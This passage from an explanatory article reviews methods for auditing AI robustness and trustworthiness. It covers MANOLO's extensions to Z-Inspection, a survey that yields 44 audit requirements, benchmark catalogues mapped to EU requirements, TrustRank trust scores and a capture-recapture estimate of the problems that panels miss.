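One proposed remedy, from the EU-funded project MANOLO, is to keep the expert panel and give it better tests. MANOLO develops efficient AI for devices with limited computing power, such as industrial robots and medical devices. *Towards the co-design, assessment, and validation of trustworthy AI* (Ofem, Risu and Sarlio-Siintola) describes the project's original plan, which was to assess trustworthiness with Z-Inspection and measure performance with a separate benchmarking component.

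In *A Survey of Methods for Assessing Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a thesis written for the project, Plachimowicz (2025) looked for technical methods to add to Z-Inspection because it "lacks detailed tools for evaluating technical robustness". This gap was the reason for the review, not a finding, but the criticism carries some weight because it comes from a project that had chosen Z-Inspection.

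The thesis is a systematic review of peer-reviewed studies published between 2018 and early 2025. It sorts the methods into five categories:

- checklist-driven frameworks, the group to which ALTAI would belong;
- formal verification tools;
- audit-based models, which organise an examination of the evidence;
- statistical methods;
- hybrid evaluation schemes, which combine several approaches.

Plachimowicz found that many methods were too general, lacked clear instructions, or didn't cover the technical side deeply enough. So replacing Z-Inspection with one of the alternatives would often have left MANOLO with the same problem. Several studies were more promising because they offered field-specific procedures and metrics linked to robustness, reliability or safety.

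The thesis therefore proposes a hybrid framework that builds technical assessment procedures into the Z-Inspection process. In the triage case, a nurse on the panel would still raise the problem of the slipping cuff, and a technical procedure would then prescribe the test with missing readings. This division of labour is sensible, but someone would still have to set the limit, and volunteers would need time to run the test.

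MANOLO has since changed Z-Inspection in another way. *Refining the TAI Approach* (2025) reports that Arcada University of Applied Sciences in Finland and Fraunhofer IIS (a sister institute of the one that produced the assessment catalogue) applied the method to the project's general-purpose optimisation tools. These tools have no fixed use, so a panel can't easily say whom a failure would harm. The partners therefore examine each tool both in general and in the project's specific use cases, an approach they call "triangulation". This gives the panel context for its questions but doesn't supply a robustness test.

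*Trustworthy Efficient AI for Cloud-Edge Computing*, the official account of MANOLO's first 18 months (to June 2025) on CORDIS, the EU's portal for research results, describes workshops based on socio-technical scenarios and says that the project has "tested and further enhanced" Z-Inspection. The tools for evaluating robustness, explainability and security were still under development. The account includes no robustness results or acceptance criteria, and it covers too early a period to show whether MANOLO adopted the hybrid framework. CORDIS also lists a first report on MANOLO's own assessment framework among the project's published documents. Up to mid-2025, at least, MANOLO seems to have developed the panel process and the measuring tools in parallel, and it had not yet shown that combining them reveals more faults.

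### Forty-four requirements for a robustness audit

Owotogbe and colleagues took a broader approach than MANOLO, listing what any robustness audit should cover regardless of the system or the auditor's framework. They searched three academic databases and Google Scholar, kept 74 of 2,890 records, and derived 43 requirements from those 74.

In July and August 2026 they invited 1,720 people they had found on GitHub and LinkedIn to rate each requirement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They received 143 responses and discarded 15 as inconsistent, random or meaningless. The other 128 participants gave 5,504 ratings, of which 81.2% were a 4 or a 5. Their comments led to many changes in wording and one new requirement, which brought the total to 44.

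The table shows how some of these requirements address the complaints, with the triage program as an invented example.

| Subject | What the audit should do | Triage program |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | State the claim, the boundary of the system, the disturbances, the assumptions and any justified exclusions | Version 2.3 copes with missing blood-pressure readings; the audit excludes flu epidemics and explains why |
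| Thresholds | State the measure, the test conditions and the acceptable result, adapted to the field | At least 990 of 1,000 patients stay in category 1, a limit that emergency doctors helped to set |
| Access | State what the auditor can inspect, for how long, and how any restrictions limit the conclusion | The auditor can't see the training data, so some test records may have been in it |
| Time and skill | State the resources and expertise required, and narrow the conclusion if any are lacking | The audit had no security expert and draws no conclusion about attacks |
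| Reassessment | Test again at planned intervals and after important changes, and define what monitoring result triggers a review | The hospital repeats the test after each update, or when the program's agreement with the senior nurse falls below 87% |

The new requirement concerns components from other companies. Two participants pointed out that auditors often can't examine a supplier's model or online service, even though the audited system depends on it. The audit should therefore identify such components, consider what would happen if they failed or changed, and state how limited access weakens the conclusion. Owotogbe and colleagues added this requirement after the survey, so nobody has rated it.

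The set of requirements is a good answer to the complaint about missing claims and thresholds, because an audit that follows it must state both. But many of the requirements can be met by disclosure alone. An auditor who tests ten records, admits that this is too few and draws a very narrow conclusion has met the requirement on resources. Readers can then see how weak the test was, but the system is no better tested. The set also doesn't specify whether a threshold of 990 patients out of 1,000 is strict enough.

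The survey is modest evidence that practitioners need these particular requirements. Only 8.3% of the people invited replied. Of the 128 participants, 57% were between 18 and 24 years old, and 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness. About a third had taken part in such assessments or audits. The literature search may also have excluded technical studies of robustness, because it required words such as "interview" or "survey". The consultancy Deloitte, which sells auditing services, helped fund the research but had no role in its design or analysis.

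The ratings also differ little between requirements. Agreement ranged only from 72% to 88%, and few people would object to good documentation or careful data checks. Practical guidance on choosing tests and thresholds tied for third-lowest, with support from 97 of the 128 participants. This is surprising, since critics complain about the lack of such guidance. One participant named the "absence of actionable, tool-agnostic guidance" as a problem, but others warned against forcing the same methods on everyone, which may partly explain the lower support.

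More importantly, nobody has tried the set of requirements in a real audit. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings show only that people find the requirements relevant, not that audits improve when auditors follow them. They suggest asking several auditors to assess the same system, some with the requirements and some without, and comparing their scope, evidence, tests and conclusions. They wouldn't expect identical reports, but the auditors should be able to explain their differences. Such a study would also provide the missing evidence on whether two panels reach the same verdict.

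### Benchmarks labelled with EU requirements

A more direct remedy for the lack of named tests is to give panels a catalogue of benchmarks. Ivanov and Penchev (2024), in *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation*, describe benchmarks for language models and label them according to the seven EU requirements. They want to add practical benchmarks to Z-Inspection so that panels can look up ways to measure the technical problems they find.

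They build on COMPL-AI, an open-source collection of about 27 benchmarks that translates the AI Act into technical requirements for language models. For Requirement 2, COMPL-AI includes five benchmarks for robustness and predictability and two for resistance to attack. Two of the five robustness and predictability benchmarks use *contrast sets*, in which a small edit to a text changes the correct answer. A model that gives the same answer before and after the edit has probably not understood the text. Another of the five checks whether a model contradicts itself, and one of the two attack benchmarks tries to divert the model from its task.

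Such a catalogue could save time for a panel assessing a chatbot, but its labels are too broad to rely on. Ivanov and Penchev label a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions "Technical Robustness and Safety", although none of its inputs are disturbed. A high score is evidence of accuracy, which is part of Requirement 2, but not of robustness in the engineers' sense. Separate labels for the requirement's four parts would have made this distinction clear.

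The labels also don't include pass marks, so they help with the complaint about missing tests but not the one about missing criteria. General benchmarks don't replace a test of the application itself, because a chatbot that handles contrast sets of film reviews well may still confuse an airline's old baggage rules with its new ones.

### Trust scores from a graph

In *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025) try to make self-assessment less subjective. They represent ALTAI's requirements, their main aspects and the components of each aspect as points in a graph, joined by arrows. They then calculate how trust spreads through the graph using PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages by their links, and TrustRank, a variant that starts from pages people have already judged trustworthy.

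In TrustRank, each point *i* receives a score *t*(*i*):

*t*(*i*) = 0.15 × *s*(*i*) + 0.85 × the sum of *t*(*j*) / *L*(*j*) over all points *j* with an arrow to *i*

Here *s*(*i*) is the point's share of the initial trust, *L*(*j*) is the number of arrows leaving *j*, and 0.85 is a common choice for the share of trust that travels along the arrows.

A toy graph of the triage program, for example, has three points: the accuracy report, robustness and the fall-back plan. All the initial trust is in the accuracy report, and arrows run in both directions between it and each of the other two points. The accuracy report scores 0.54, and the other two score 0.23 each.

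If another assessor decides that the accuracy report is irrelevant to the fall-back plan and deletes that arrow, the robustness score doubles to 0.46, even though nobody has tested the program or learned anything new about its robustness.

The calculation is objective, since two people with the same graph and the same initial trust will get the same scores. But people still have to decide which points to include, where the arrows go and what to trust at the start. The method therefore moves the subjective judgement from the answers to the graph, where outsiders may find it harder to notice. Papademas and colleagues demonstrate the method on a hypothetical system, so there is no evidence yet that systems with high scores fail less often. The graph could still help a panel identify the components that many others depend on, which should be tested first.

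### The case for leaving tests open

Defenders of flexible frameworks have three main arguments for not prescribing tests. One is that fixed tests go out of date. For example, Ivanov and Penchev describe HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, in their benchmark catalogue as easy for people, who score 95.6%, and hard for machines, which score under 50%. But OpenAI had reported a score of about 95% for GPT-4 in 2023, the year before the catalogue appeared. A framework that required HellaSwag would soon have stopped distinguishing good models from mediocre ones.

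This is a good argument against fixed questions but not against a written specification, because a team can keep the same specification and draw new test cases each time. The triage hospital would need to revise its specification only if the equipment, the patients or medical opinion changed.

Another argument, also found in AI Verify and the AI Act, is that what counts as failure depends on context. MANOLO's experience supports this, because its partners needed specific use cases before they could properly assess general-purpose tools. Owotogbe and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their survey, advising standards bodies to define how developers must support a robustness claim without prescribing one test, metric or threshold for everyone.

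However, a framework can require a limit without choosing the number, as the AI Act does. Contexts also have more in common than the argument implies. Hospitals with triage programs worry about largely the same failures, so an association of emergency doctors could propose a limit for all such programs and ask any hospital that departs from it to explain why. This would also reconcile two of the 44 requirements, that similar claims have common acceptance rules and that limits be adapted to each field.

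The best-supported argument is that panels find problems nobody has written a test for, such as the absent callers in Copenhagen and the shallow breaths in Brescia. These findings are a reason to hold a panel before testing, but not to skip the test.

The cases can't show how many problems the panels missed, because each system had only one panel. A second, independent panel would make a rough estimate possible with a method that biologists use to count fish. If the panels find *n*₁ and *n*₂ problems, and *m* of these are the same, the total is roughly:

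*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose one panel finds 20 problems and the other 15, with 10 in common. The second panel has found half of the first panel's problems, so its 15 are probably about half of all the problems, for a total of about 30. Together the panels have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate will be too low if the panels share blind spots, which is likely if they have the same training. Recruiting the second panel from outside the network that supplied the first would therefore be better.
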